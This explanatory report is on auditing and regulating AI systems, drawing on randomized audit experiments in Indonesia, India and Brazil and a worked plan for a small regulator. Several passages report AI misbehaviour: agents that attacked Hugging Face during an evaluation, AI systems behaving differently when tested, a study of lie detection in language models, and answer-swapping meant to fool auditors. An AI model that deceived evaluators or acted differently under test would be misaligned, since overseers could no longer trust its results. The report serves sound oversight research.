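A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the missing material in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November 2026. A week later, the company refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. In the published reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Committee members can thus read METR's conclusion that AI progress is accelerating, but they cannot check much of the evidence for it.

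### What California makes companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic let these evaluators in voluntarily. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require them to admit an outside evaluator.

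According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the duty to report because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack apparently injured nobody, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. Like the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, the exclusion of evaluations has the drawback of covering tests that harm another company.

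The gap in the law made little difference this time, because OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, a day after finding the evidence. It would matter more if the victim noticed nothing and the developer preferred to stay quiet. Even under a broader reporting duty, a company could report only what it knew. OpenAI could not have reported the attack before 20 July, four days after Hugging Face told the public about it.

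## Field experiments on inspection, participation and published audits

Nobody has randomly assigned expert reviewers to some AI systems and public registers to others, so the AI cases cannot show what a different kind of oversight would have achieved. Amsterdam might have dropped Smart Check without outside advice, and the Dutch police might have improved their records without an audit. Economists have run such experiments in other fields, on village roads in Indonesia and factories in India. In Brazil, a government lottery created something close to an experiment on mayors.

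### Digging up roads in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested two ways of stopping officials from stealing money meant for village roads on the Indonesian island of Java. The study covered 608 villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900, more than a village government normally spent in a year, and officials had many chances to steal some of the money.

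Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before work began, that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project. The usual chance of an inspection was about 4%. Separately, he tried to involve more residents. Village officials already had to explain their spending at three open meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head decided whom to invite. In 401 randomly chosen villages, Olken had 300 or 500 extra invitations handed out before each meeting. In about half of these villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the replies.

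Every village therefore had some disclosure, and the invitations brought it more readers.

The villages' accounts always balanced, so Olken estimated the missing money by working out independently what each road had cost. Engineers dug ten square holes at random points in each road, measured the layers of material, and used the road's length and width to estimate the total quantity. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers what the materials cost, and asked workers what they had earned. Some sand always blows off a truck, so the team also built four short test roads from known quantities to learn how much normally disappears. If a village had paid for 100 truckloads of rock and the engineers found 75 after allowing for normal losses, a quarter was missing.

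Officials hid almost all the missing money by overstating the quantities of materials used. They reported prices honestly, presumably because anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but few people will dig up a road to measure how much it contains.

The threat of a guaranteed audit cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. The effect is barely statistically significant for the roads alone, but more clearly significant when culverts and other small works are included. The engineers measured the works before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited early did no better than the rest, so the threat seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

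Officials still could not account for almost a fifth of the money, even though they knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, which rarely proved theft. This resembles the paperwork audits of online platforms, but it also gives some support to auditing paperwork, because villages with better administration scores had less money missing, whereas the auditors' scores for the physical road did not predict missing money.

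Some officials may also have switched to a benefit the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. They may have been hired because they were reliable workers, though Olken finds favouritism somewhat more likely.

### Why participation stopped some thefts

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and most of the newcomers were ordinary villagers. But missing spending overall fell by only two or three percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

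The effect on wages was much larger than the average. In villages that received only invitations, the missing share of spending on unskilled labour fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation. The missing share of spending on materials, which made up most of the cost, did not change. Officials often stole wages by persuading people to work for free and then billing the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this could demand her wages. Nobody had a comparable personal claim to the missing gravel, so each villager could leave it to someone else to complain.

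Olken found little sign that villagers knew more about missing wages than about missing materials, as they might have if workers found wage theft easier to detect. The invitations reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and could not attend the meetings. He treats this evidence as suggestive because he did not randomly assign where workers came from.

Comment forms reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine points when schoolchildren took them home, but not when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads' forms came back with more favourable comments even though more money was missing in those villages, probably because the heads had given them to the project's supporters. An AI company that chooses which users an evaluator interviews could produce the same effect.

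In the housing benefit example, a claimant contesting her own investigation is like the unpaid worker. The model's overall error rate is more like the gravel, because it affects everyone a little, so nobody has a strong reason to spend weeks studying it.

The audits combined expert inspection with public disclosure, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecution was rare, so officials mainly had to fear shame, repayment and losing the next election. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, missing spending fell to an estimated 6%. The experiment therefore supports expert audits that report to the public, but it cannot show how well the same audits would have worked if only the ministry had read them.

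### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as employers do in New York and platforms do under the Digital Services Act. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type in the area studied, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

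*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

| Usual system | Change in the experiment | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| The plant picked its auditor | The researchers assigned one at random | Plants could shop for a lenient auditor |
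| The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Auditors depended on the plant and could not afford proper tests |
| Hardly anyone checked the auditor's work | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Auditors could invent results |
| Accuracy earned nothing extra | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy | Careful work cost more and paid no better |

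Rechecking even a fifth of the work makes widespread fabrication risky for an auditor. If an auditor invented the readings for 15 plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, there would be about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) that at least one of them would be revisited.

The repeat readings showed that auditors under the usual system underreported pollution. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 73% of the ordinary plants as just under the legal limit and 7% as over it. When the engineers measured the same plants, 19% were just under the limit and 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

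The changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The firms clearly knew how to measure pollution, but they had been doing it badly, or not at all, when the plant was the customer. This is the best evidence in any of the cases that an auditor's independence can matter more than its expertise.

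Plants with the new kind of audit also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom when a plant was slightly over. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increase the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the reduction by about half, though it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

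The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually begin to collude with the auditors.

In a companion experiment, the same four economists and the regulator doubled the number of government inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reported that compliance rose only slightly. Officials were already good at finding the worst polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them.

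These results did not depend on publicity, since the audit reports went only to the plant and the regulator. Expert review can therefore work without public disclosure when a regulator can check the experts and is able and willing to punish the violations they find. Gujarat's regulator had shown that willingness by disconnecting the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

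3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the researchers later promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Publishing audits before an election

Brazil's programme gave every selected municipality an expert audit, but the date when the public could read the findings varied. In 2003 the federal government started choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days. It posted a summary of their findings online and gave it to the media. In one town, the auditors found that a company had charged five million reais for a road that should have cost about one million. The company had also given the mayor's family an apartment.

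Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the municipal elections of October 2004 to measure the effect of publishing audit reports. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election. In 205 of them, the report was published before the election, and the other 168 were audited afterwards. Because a lottery had decided the order of the audits, the researchers could compare mayors with equally bad records according to whether voters knew about those records when they voted.

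On average, publishing the audits made little difference to whether a mayor was re-elected, but the effect depended on what the auditors had found. A published report of two violations, such as a rigged tender and an inflated invoice, reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and a report of three reduced it by almost 14. Mayors with no violations seemed to benefit. Voters apparently already assumed their mayor was somewhat corrupt, and changed their minds only when the report was better or worse than they expected.

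Local radio made these effects much larger. In municipalities with one local AM station, three violations reduced the mayor's chances by about 16 points, compared with less than 4 points in municipalities with none. A clean report raised the mayor's chances by about 17 points if there was a station to broadcast it. Few Brazilians in small towns read newspapers, and a summary on a government website probably reached hardly anyone by itself.

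This is good evidence that intermediaries matter, but it is weaker than the evidence from the lottery. Towns did not get radio stations at random, so those that have one may differ in other ways. Ferraz and Finan accounted for education, income, population density and several other differences, and the pattern remained. Another weakness is that the link between violations and votes is statistically significant, by a lenient standard, only when they leave out 11 municipalities with more than five violations or let the effect level off at high numbers of violations.

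Later research suggests that voters play a smaller role. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by about 8%, mainly because officials feared legal consequences rather than electoral defeat. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reported seven coordinated trials in six countries and found no overall evidence that typical nonpartisan information campaigns changed how people voted. Many such campaigns inform voters individually, whereas people who hear a radio broadcast also know that their neighbours have heard it, which may explain part of the difference from earlier findings. Even so, a government should not expect publication alone to make anyone act on a critical audit.

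### How far the results apply to AI

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gujarat experiment in a survey of how fields other than AI organise audits. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make those who build and use algorithms accountable, and that much depends on how governments design the system in which auditors work.

The findings about incentives probably apply most directly to AI. An auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please a software company as to please a textile plant. But the Gujarat reforms also needed a second engineer who could measure the same chimney and get nearly the same answer. Olken could likewise measure the cost of a road, and could even build one with known contents to test his method.

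A second auditor could check some claims about AI systems, for example by recalculating a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same applicant records or reviewing a sample of parking fines to see how many were wrong. The method would have to be standardized first, since New York's auditors calculated even simple ratios differently. A regulator could also adapt Olken's test roads by planting known faults in a copy of a system and counting how many an auditor finds.

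Other claims have no agreed measure. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a platform has adequately assessed its risks to elections, or about which of Amsterdam's four measures of unfairness matters most. If a regulator paid them according to how closely they agreed, they would learn to predict each other's opinions, even when those opinions were wrong.

AI systems also change. In Gujarat, the median repeat visit took place ten days after the auditor's visit, and a company can replace a model in less time. Whoever repeats the test would need a saved copy of the version the auditor examined, along with its settings and any filters around it.

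An AI system may behave differently when someone is testing it. Factories could do this too, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a manager could switch on a filter for the day. Unannounced repeat visits made such cheating harder. Surprise is less useful against software that can recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced their pollution while the tests lasted, so a surprise laboratory test would have had the same result. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for an AI model is to examine records of its ordinary use, which usually requires the company's cooperation or a legal order.

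Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, while three accounting firms carried out most of the first platform audits. Even fewer organisations can test the most capable AI models. A lottery among four evaluators would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient one, but it could assign an evaluator that specialises in deception to assess biological weapons risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would also suit AI companies better than a new evaluator every year.

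The largest difference may be what happens after an honest report. Factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and Brazilian mayors could be voted out. New York's audit law sets no penalty for a bad result, so more honest audits alone would not stop an employer from using a biased tool.

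## What a regulator with few technical staff can do

Teams of engineers dug up the roads in Java and measured the chimneys in Gujarat, but a regulator of AI systems may have only two people who could do comparable work.

Suppose such a regulator oversees 200 AI systems that employers, landlords, lenders and public bodies use in one region. Besides its two technical specialists, it has eight lawyers and inspectors. After leave, training and meetings, each person has about 150 days a year for casework, so the specialists have 300 days between them. That is a day and a half per system, which is too little to test anything properly. Their colleagues have 1,200 days. The regulator should therefore keep the specialists for questions that nobody else can answer, and it might divide the year like this:

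| Step | Lawyers and inspectors | Days | Specialists | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the systems | Send questionnaires and compare the answers with contracts | 120 | Settle doubtful cases | 10 |
| Rank them | Sort by the harm an error could do | 60 | Check borderline cases and a random sample | 20 |
| Demand evidence | Check 80 error profiles for gaps | 400 | Examine the methods behind 40 of them | 60 |
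| Test from outside | Send applications to ten systems | 200 | Design the tests and analyse the results | 50 |
| Call in specialists | Interview staff and manage contracts | 100 | Examine two systems and supervise outside reviews of eight | 100 |
| Act | Write orders and hear objections | 200 | Explain the evidence | 30 |
| Publish | Write up cases and answer questions | 120 | Check the figures | 30 |

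### Finding and ranking the systems

Finding the AI systems in use takes almost no technical skill, and American insurance regulators have already drafted a form for it. The form appears in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators. Ten states agreed to try it between January and September 2026. For each part of its business, such as marketing, claims or fraud detection, an insurer reports how many AI models it uses, how many directly affect consumers, how many have a material financial effect, and how many it introduced in the past year. If the answers show only a few low-risk models, the examiner can stop there. Otherwise, further forms cover governance, high-risk systems and data.

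In August the association renamed the form the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the new name should reduce confusion about the form's purpose, which is to gather evidence, not to certify or rate anyone.

A regulator can learn more by asking about each part of a business than by asking "Do you use AI?", because organisations can overlook their own systems. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, interviewed officials who had seen Canada, Brazil and Singapore use checklists for buying AI. One described a welfare case management system that escaped scrutiny because the agency had not set out to buy AI, even though the product had an AI component that decided which claims caseworkers saw first. A city's camera study of parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood escaped scrutiny because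 the contract was too small to trigger the full procurement process. Systems that an agency builds itself never go through procurement, which was a serious obstacle in Brazil. An inspector can find many of these systems by asking what determines the order in which staff see cases, and by comparing the answers with payments to software companies and the job titles of the organisation's own developers.

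A lawyer can do most of the ranking. She needs to know how many people a system affects, what they could lose, and how long it would take to correct a mistake. A tool that rejects tenants ranks above one that sorts invoices, however sophisticated the latter is. The American form lets insurers decide which of their systems are "high risk", although examiners may ask how they decided. The regulator would do better to rank the systems itself, since operators have an incentive to choose the lower category.

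Suppose the regulator concludes that 80 of the 200 systems influence decisions about people and 120 do not. The specialists should examine ten of the 120, chosen at random. If 12 of the 120 did influence such decisions, the specialists would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of them. Finding one would be a reason to check more.

### Putting the burden of proof on the operator

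Cofone and Strandburg would count a missing error profile against the operator. A regulator this small needs a stricter rule, under which no one may use any of the 80 systems until its operator has filed a profile. If the regulator must prove a system faulty before anything changes, the operator gains from every month of delay. Under the stricter rule, delay keeps the operator from using its system, so it has a reason to file quickly.

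Aviation already assumes that a system is invalid until whoever deploys it demonstrates otherwise, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the same default for high-stakes AI. European liability law is moving partway toward this rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes companies disclose evidence, and it lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. But the directive helps only people who sue after suffering harm, whereas the regulator's rule would apply before a system is used.

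The rule needs a legal basis. A regulator without the power to ban a system might still be able to make the profile a condition of a licence, a public contract or a grant. The rule should also account for the harm that switching off an existing system can do, which the Dutch state auditors warned about. It could require a profile from the first day for new systems and within six months for existing ones. If stopping a system would leave people without their benefits, the regulator could allow it to keep running until a set date.

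Software companies and their customers should have to prove different things. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the provider supply evidence of what its system can do and where it fails, while the organisation using it justifies that use in its own setting. An assessor then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, a company might test a tenant-screening model on 50,000 applicants in the capital, and a housing association in a small town might use it with a stricter cut-off. The company's test didn't measure the model's errors under those conditions, so the association has to test the model on its own applicants.

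An inspector can reject many profiles without specialist help. She can see that a profile gives percentages without counts, omits a group, describes last year's version or gives only an overall average. She can also ask for numbers when an operator says a person checks every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An operator that relies on human review should therefore report how often its reviewers overrule the system. If they have never done so in 10,000 cases, the inspector has good reason to doubt the review.

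### The objection that checklists need experts too

Zick and colleagues think generalists can't complete the technical parts of a checklist properly. A checklist helps a pilot fly more safely, but it doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. An official without training may accept an answer that sounds plausible but is quite different from a satisfactory one.

To test this, Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard computing lab to find ways to follow the text of one checklist while defeating its purpose. The lab's members mostly did this by reading the requirements narrowly. For example, a vendor might say its model was too complex to explain, and an official might not know that a simpler model is often just as accurate. A vendor of a model that decides who gets a vaccine first might list the age, gender and race of the patients in its training data. An official could confirm that these matched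 the local population without thinking to ask how many patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line.

A good form prevents some of these mistakes. An error profile, for example, would show lopsided errors like those of COMPAS. But a form can't reveal that a model accurately predicts the wrong thing. Zick and colleagues describe a model that estimates how ill people are from their past use of healthcare. It may predict use very well for every group and still lead to too little care for people who had trouble seeing a doctor in the past.

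The objection is strongest for questions about whether a test was adequate, and weaker for questions about whether the test exists, who can change the model, or whether the contract gives the operator any rights. Using its framework, the Court of Audit exposed serious failures in the Netherlands with the second kind of question. In the worked year, inspectors check all 80 profiles for gaps, and the specialists judge the methods behind the 40 with the most at stake. A cleverly misleading profile among the other 40 could go unnoticed.

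### Testing from outside

The regulator can test some systems without the operator's help. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, calls this an "empirical audit" and suggests it as a first step before a technical audit. One of the four, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has used digital mystery shoppers to study price comparison sites. The Advertising Standards Authority created digital avatars to check whether children were seeing gambling advertisements.

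Suppose the regulator suspects that an employer's hiring tool disadvantages people with foreign names. Inspectors write and send 400 pairs of applications with equivalent qualifications and experience, one in each pair under a common local name and the other under a foreign name. The employer invites 30% of the applicants with local names to an interview and 22% of those with foreign names.

The standard error of the difference measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. Here it is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 400), or about 3.1 percentage points. The eight-point gap is about 2.6 times that, which chance alone would rarely produce. With 100 applications per group instead of 400, the standard error doubles to about 6.2 points. The same gap is then only 1.3 times the standard error and proves little, even though the impact ratio is still 0.73.

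A small test can also fail to detect bias. If the true gap is eight points and the regulator flags only gaps larger than two standard errors, a test with 100 applications per group would miss the gap about three times in four, and a test with 400 per group would still miss it about one time in four.

Inspectors should record the result of each pair, because this can make the same test more informative. Suppose the employer invited both applicants in 60 of the 400 pairs, only the one with the local name in another 60, and only the one with the foreign name in 28. Only the 88 pairs with different outcomes are evidence of whether the name mattered. The difference between 60 and 28 is 32, or about 3.4 standard errors (32 ÷ √88), which is stronger evidence than the 2.6 from the simpler calculation.

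An inspector can write and send the applications, but a specialist should choose the sample size and check that the pairs match. The specialist should also limit how many comparisons the regulator makes. Testing ten systems for six kinds of bias each would take 60 comparisons, and about three would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% level. Retesting those three would be a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful accusation.

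Sending fake applications tests the employer's whole process, so it can't show whether the tool or a recruiter caused a gap in results. It also wastes recruiters' time, and in some places the regulator would need legal permission to do it. Invented people won't work for a system that draws on tax records or bank accounts. In that case, the regulator could design a test for the operator to run on real records, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam, and send an inspector to observe.

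### How much access an auditor needs

A company may refuse to show an auditor the inside of its model but offer her more queries instead. In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues tested when that is a good trade by simulating auditors with different amounts of data, computing power and access to the model. Data meant the number of queries or recorded answers. Computing power meant the size of the auditor's "probe", a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the raw score behind it, to the "hidden layers" where the model does its intermediate calculations.

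| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How much the model's average prediction differs between two groups | Whether the developer passed on the model's genuine answer or swapped in another | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families |
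| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Access to the model's internals | Access to one hidden layer |

More queries reduced the average error of the fairness estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside the model.

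The results were different for detecting manipulation. Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who receives an awkward query and secretly returns the model's answer to a similar query instead. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final yes-or-no answers, the probes stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the original query, another 0.05. Once the auditor had access beyond the final answers, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

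For lies, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on the same scale, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data could replace some of this access, but not all. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 they reached with one layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. Scores from the reply text alone varied widely by model, from 0.91 on Gemma to 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

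The probes scored this high on lies like those in their training data, where someone had instructed the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on new kinds, and on one new kind they did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made them worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had fit the training examples too closely.

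The simulations differ greatly from a real audit. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data, while Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs. For the fairness task, the probes learned from more than 1,100 models whose true fairness gaps the researchers knew, and no regulator has such a collection. The fairness gap compares average predictions, so it doesn't show how often a system is wrong about each group. Some of the charts show the best of 64 attempts. The language models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the lies came from a benchmark.

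A small regulator that wants to know whether a hiring tool favours one group can accept thousands of queries instead of access to the model's internals. If it suspects that the company is doctoring the answers, it should demand internal access, or send some of the same queries through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. More queries through the company's audit channel won't help in that case.

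### Borrowing specialists

By this point the regulator might have ten systems with suspicious results or evidence it can't interpret. If its specialists have time to examine only two thoroughly, it has to borrow expertise for the other eight. Many authorities are short of technical expertise. According to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), the national authorities under the EU's AI Act have little or none in assessing AI, depending on the country.

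Regulators can share staff. If five of them each have two specialists, a joint unit of ten could include experts in statistics, security and language models. The four British regulators in the DRCF have a more limited arrangement. Their AI Audit Skill Share group brings together technical experts from each regulator, and its March session covered how to use formal powers to get useful information from companies (DRCF, 2026). The group costs little to run and is probably valuable, but it is a forum and has no staff to lend. A joint unit would also have to decide whose cases come first. Zick and colleagues found that even where governments had an expert unit, its staff had to work hard to persuade agencies to ask for help.

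The regulator can also hire private auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can commission a report on a company from a "skilled person", and it might use this power for algorithms. The DRCF's 2022 paper notes that delegating audits reduces a regulator's control over them but lets it cover more systems. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 to review Smart Check. At that price, eight reviews would cost €280,000, or €1,400 for each of the 200 systems. Operators could pay this through a yearly charge like the platform fee under the Digital Services Act.

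The regulator should choose these auditors and pay them from a common fund. It should also recheck some of their work without warning, as the Gujarat researchers did. Its own specialists could rerun a few tests from each review, which would take about five days per system. Someone also has to check that the auditors are competent, and Zick and colleagues expect that governments will eventually need a body to certify them.

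Universities are cheaper and less dependent on the companies. Their work includes the Cornell students' search for New York's hiring audits and the Harvard lab that found a way around the procurement checklist. Researchers usually have only black-box access, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out, so universities are best suited to outside tests and to designing methods. They are a poor choice for urgent cases, such as a landlord's software that is rejecting families this month. Researchers also want to publish, which is good for the public but may conflict with the confidentiality that comes with inside access.

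### Using AI to examine AI

Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of 35 financial supervisors used AI in 2026, up from about a quarter a year earlier. Their most common use was summarising documents. Some projects are still experiments. In BIS's *Project AISE* (2026), for example, central bankers are trying out AI for supervision on synthetic payments data.

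The CMA has gone further by building AI agents that go through online purchases as a customer would and record what the sites show, including "drip pricing", where a shop adds compulsory fees during checkout. According to the DRCF (2026), the agents helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others. The FCA tried using similar AI to find websites that make it hard to cancel a service. It worked quickly but sometimes misread pages, and people still had to check the results. Both regulators examined websites, which is easier than examining a model that makes decisions about people. But the same kind of agent could fill in the 800 applications for an outside test.

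Researchers are also building tools that check AI systems against the law. In a case study in *Governance-as-Code* (2026), automated checks on an advice chatbot detected all eight problems that a manual audit had confirmed. One was that the company kept rebuilding the chatbot's document collection without reassessing it. Over three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Another was that staff reviewed only 50 of 12,000 answers a day. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems the tool would miss. The tool also needed the company's internal records, which a regulator would first have to obtain.

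Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, report promising results from AI agents that look for gaps in compliance and suggest remedies, but tested only nine AI systems. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared language models with legal experts on judging compliance with the EU's AI Act and found both promise and limitations. Models have improved a great deal since, so its results probably understate what they can do now. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) warns that even models that come close to human agreement on benchmark tasks can be opaque and poorly calibrated, so their confidence is a bad guide to whether they are right. An operator could easily challenge an order that rested on such a judgement.

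*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many simpler compliance checkers help a company work out which rules apply but don't help it produce evidence. Only four of the twelve checkers studied covered the article on record-keeping, and only four covered the article on accuracy, robustness and security.

The invented regulator can best use an AI model for a first reading of all 80 profiles, to list missing counts, contradictory dates and claims without evidence. An inspector then checks each listed problem and rereads ten randomly chosen profiles that the model passed. If the model had missed something in a fifth of the profiles it passed, there would be about a 90% chance that the ten included at least one of them. The regulator should also avoid using a company's model to judge that company, a problem the investigators at OpenAI could not avoid.

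### Announced and unannounced inspections

The regulator also has to decide how much to tell operators about its plans. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically for inspections of data deletion. When people ask a company to delete their data, the company should also remove the data's influence from any model it has trained. Doing this thoroughly makes the model less accurate, so the company has an incentive to do it badly.

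In this model, the company chooses how much of the data to leave unremoved (ε), and the auditor chooses how many tests to run (*m*). In the simplest version, the chance of catching the company is 1 − e^(−*m*ε). If ε is 0.2, five tests catch it about 63% of the time and ten tests about 86%. A company that removes less of the data has a larger ε and is easier to catch. Each test costs money. If the company fails any test, it pays a fine and has to repair its AI model.

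"Disclosed" auditing here means that the auditor announces how many tests she will run, though not when, before the company decides what to do. If the number is secret, she can't use it to influence the company, so she picks the number that brings in the most fines after costs. If she announces it, the company reacts, and she can choose the number with that reaction in mind. She could always announce the number she would have picked in secret, so announcing never leaves her worse off. Lin and colleagues prove that it always leaves her better off.

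But "better off" refers to the auditor's score, which is her income from fines, minus her costs, plus a measure of how well the company complies. If she cares enough about the money, she will announce fewer tests than she would have carried out in secret, and the company will delete less. Announcing can therefore save the regulator money but leave the people who asked for deletion worse off. This doesn't happen if the auditor gives enough weight to compliance.

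The model assumes that tests are independent and that the auditor knows a lot about the company's system. The simulations used a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The results are a weak guide to inspecting hiring tools, but the point about commitment probably still applies, since people in Javanese villages stole less when they knew an audit was certain. The regulator could announce that it will examine ten of the 80 systems in depth, but keep secret which systems it will examine and when. If it also stopped treating fines as income, it would have less reason to announce too few examinations.

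### Acting and publishing

Fines alone would deter few operators at this rate of inspection. If the ten were chosen at random, each operator would have a one in eight chance of an inspection. An operator that saved €40,000 by skipping its bias tests would expect to profit unless the fine was more than €320,000, even if every inspection exposed the omission. The rule on error profiles doesn't have this weakness, because the regulator can see from an operator's file that the profile is missing and stop the system without inspecting it.

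Lawyers should lead this stage. They give the operator a chance to respond, then order it to stop using, change or retest the system by a fixed date. The specialists need to write a short explanation that a judge can follow, and to say how the operator can show that it has fixed the problem. For the employer in the outside test, the evidence could be a new test with 400 applications per group, which the regulator designs and the employer pays for.

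Each profile should have an expiry date. The DRCF's 2022 paper notes that companies retrain some models weekly or even daily, and that old performance figures may no longer hold. A model's performance can also get worse without any change to the model. Zick and colleagues give the example of a new medical guideline that lowers the age for cancer screening, so that a model trained on older patients receives scans of younger ones. The regulator could require a new profile every year and after any major change to the model or to the people it assesses.

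Zick and colleagues argue that publication is necessary even with good experts, because no expert catches everything. The regulator should publish the 80 error profiles, its orders and the results of its outside tests, including the number of applications used in each test. It should also publish tests that found no problems, so that readers can see whether a system passed with 400 applications per group or with 40. It can withhold the details of future tests and anything that would help people cheat.

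The regulator should also publish the names and purposes of the 120 systems it ranked as low-stakes. Its specialists examined only ten of them, and an employee, a customer or a union may know that one of the others is used to decide more than its operator admitted.
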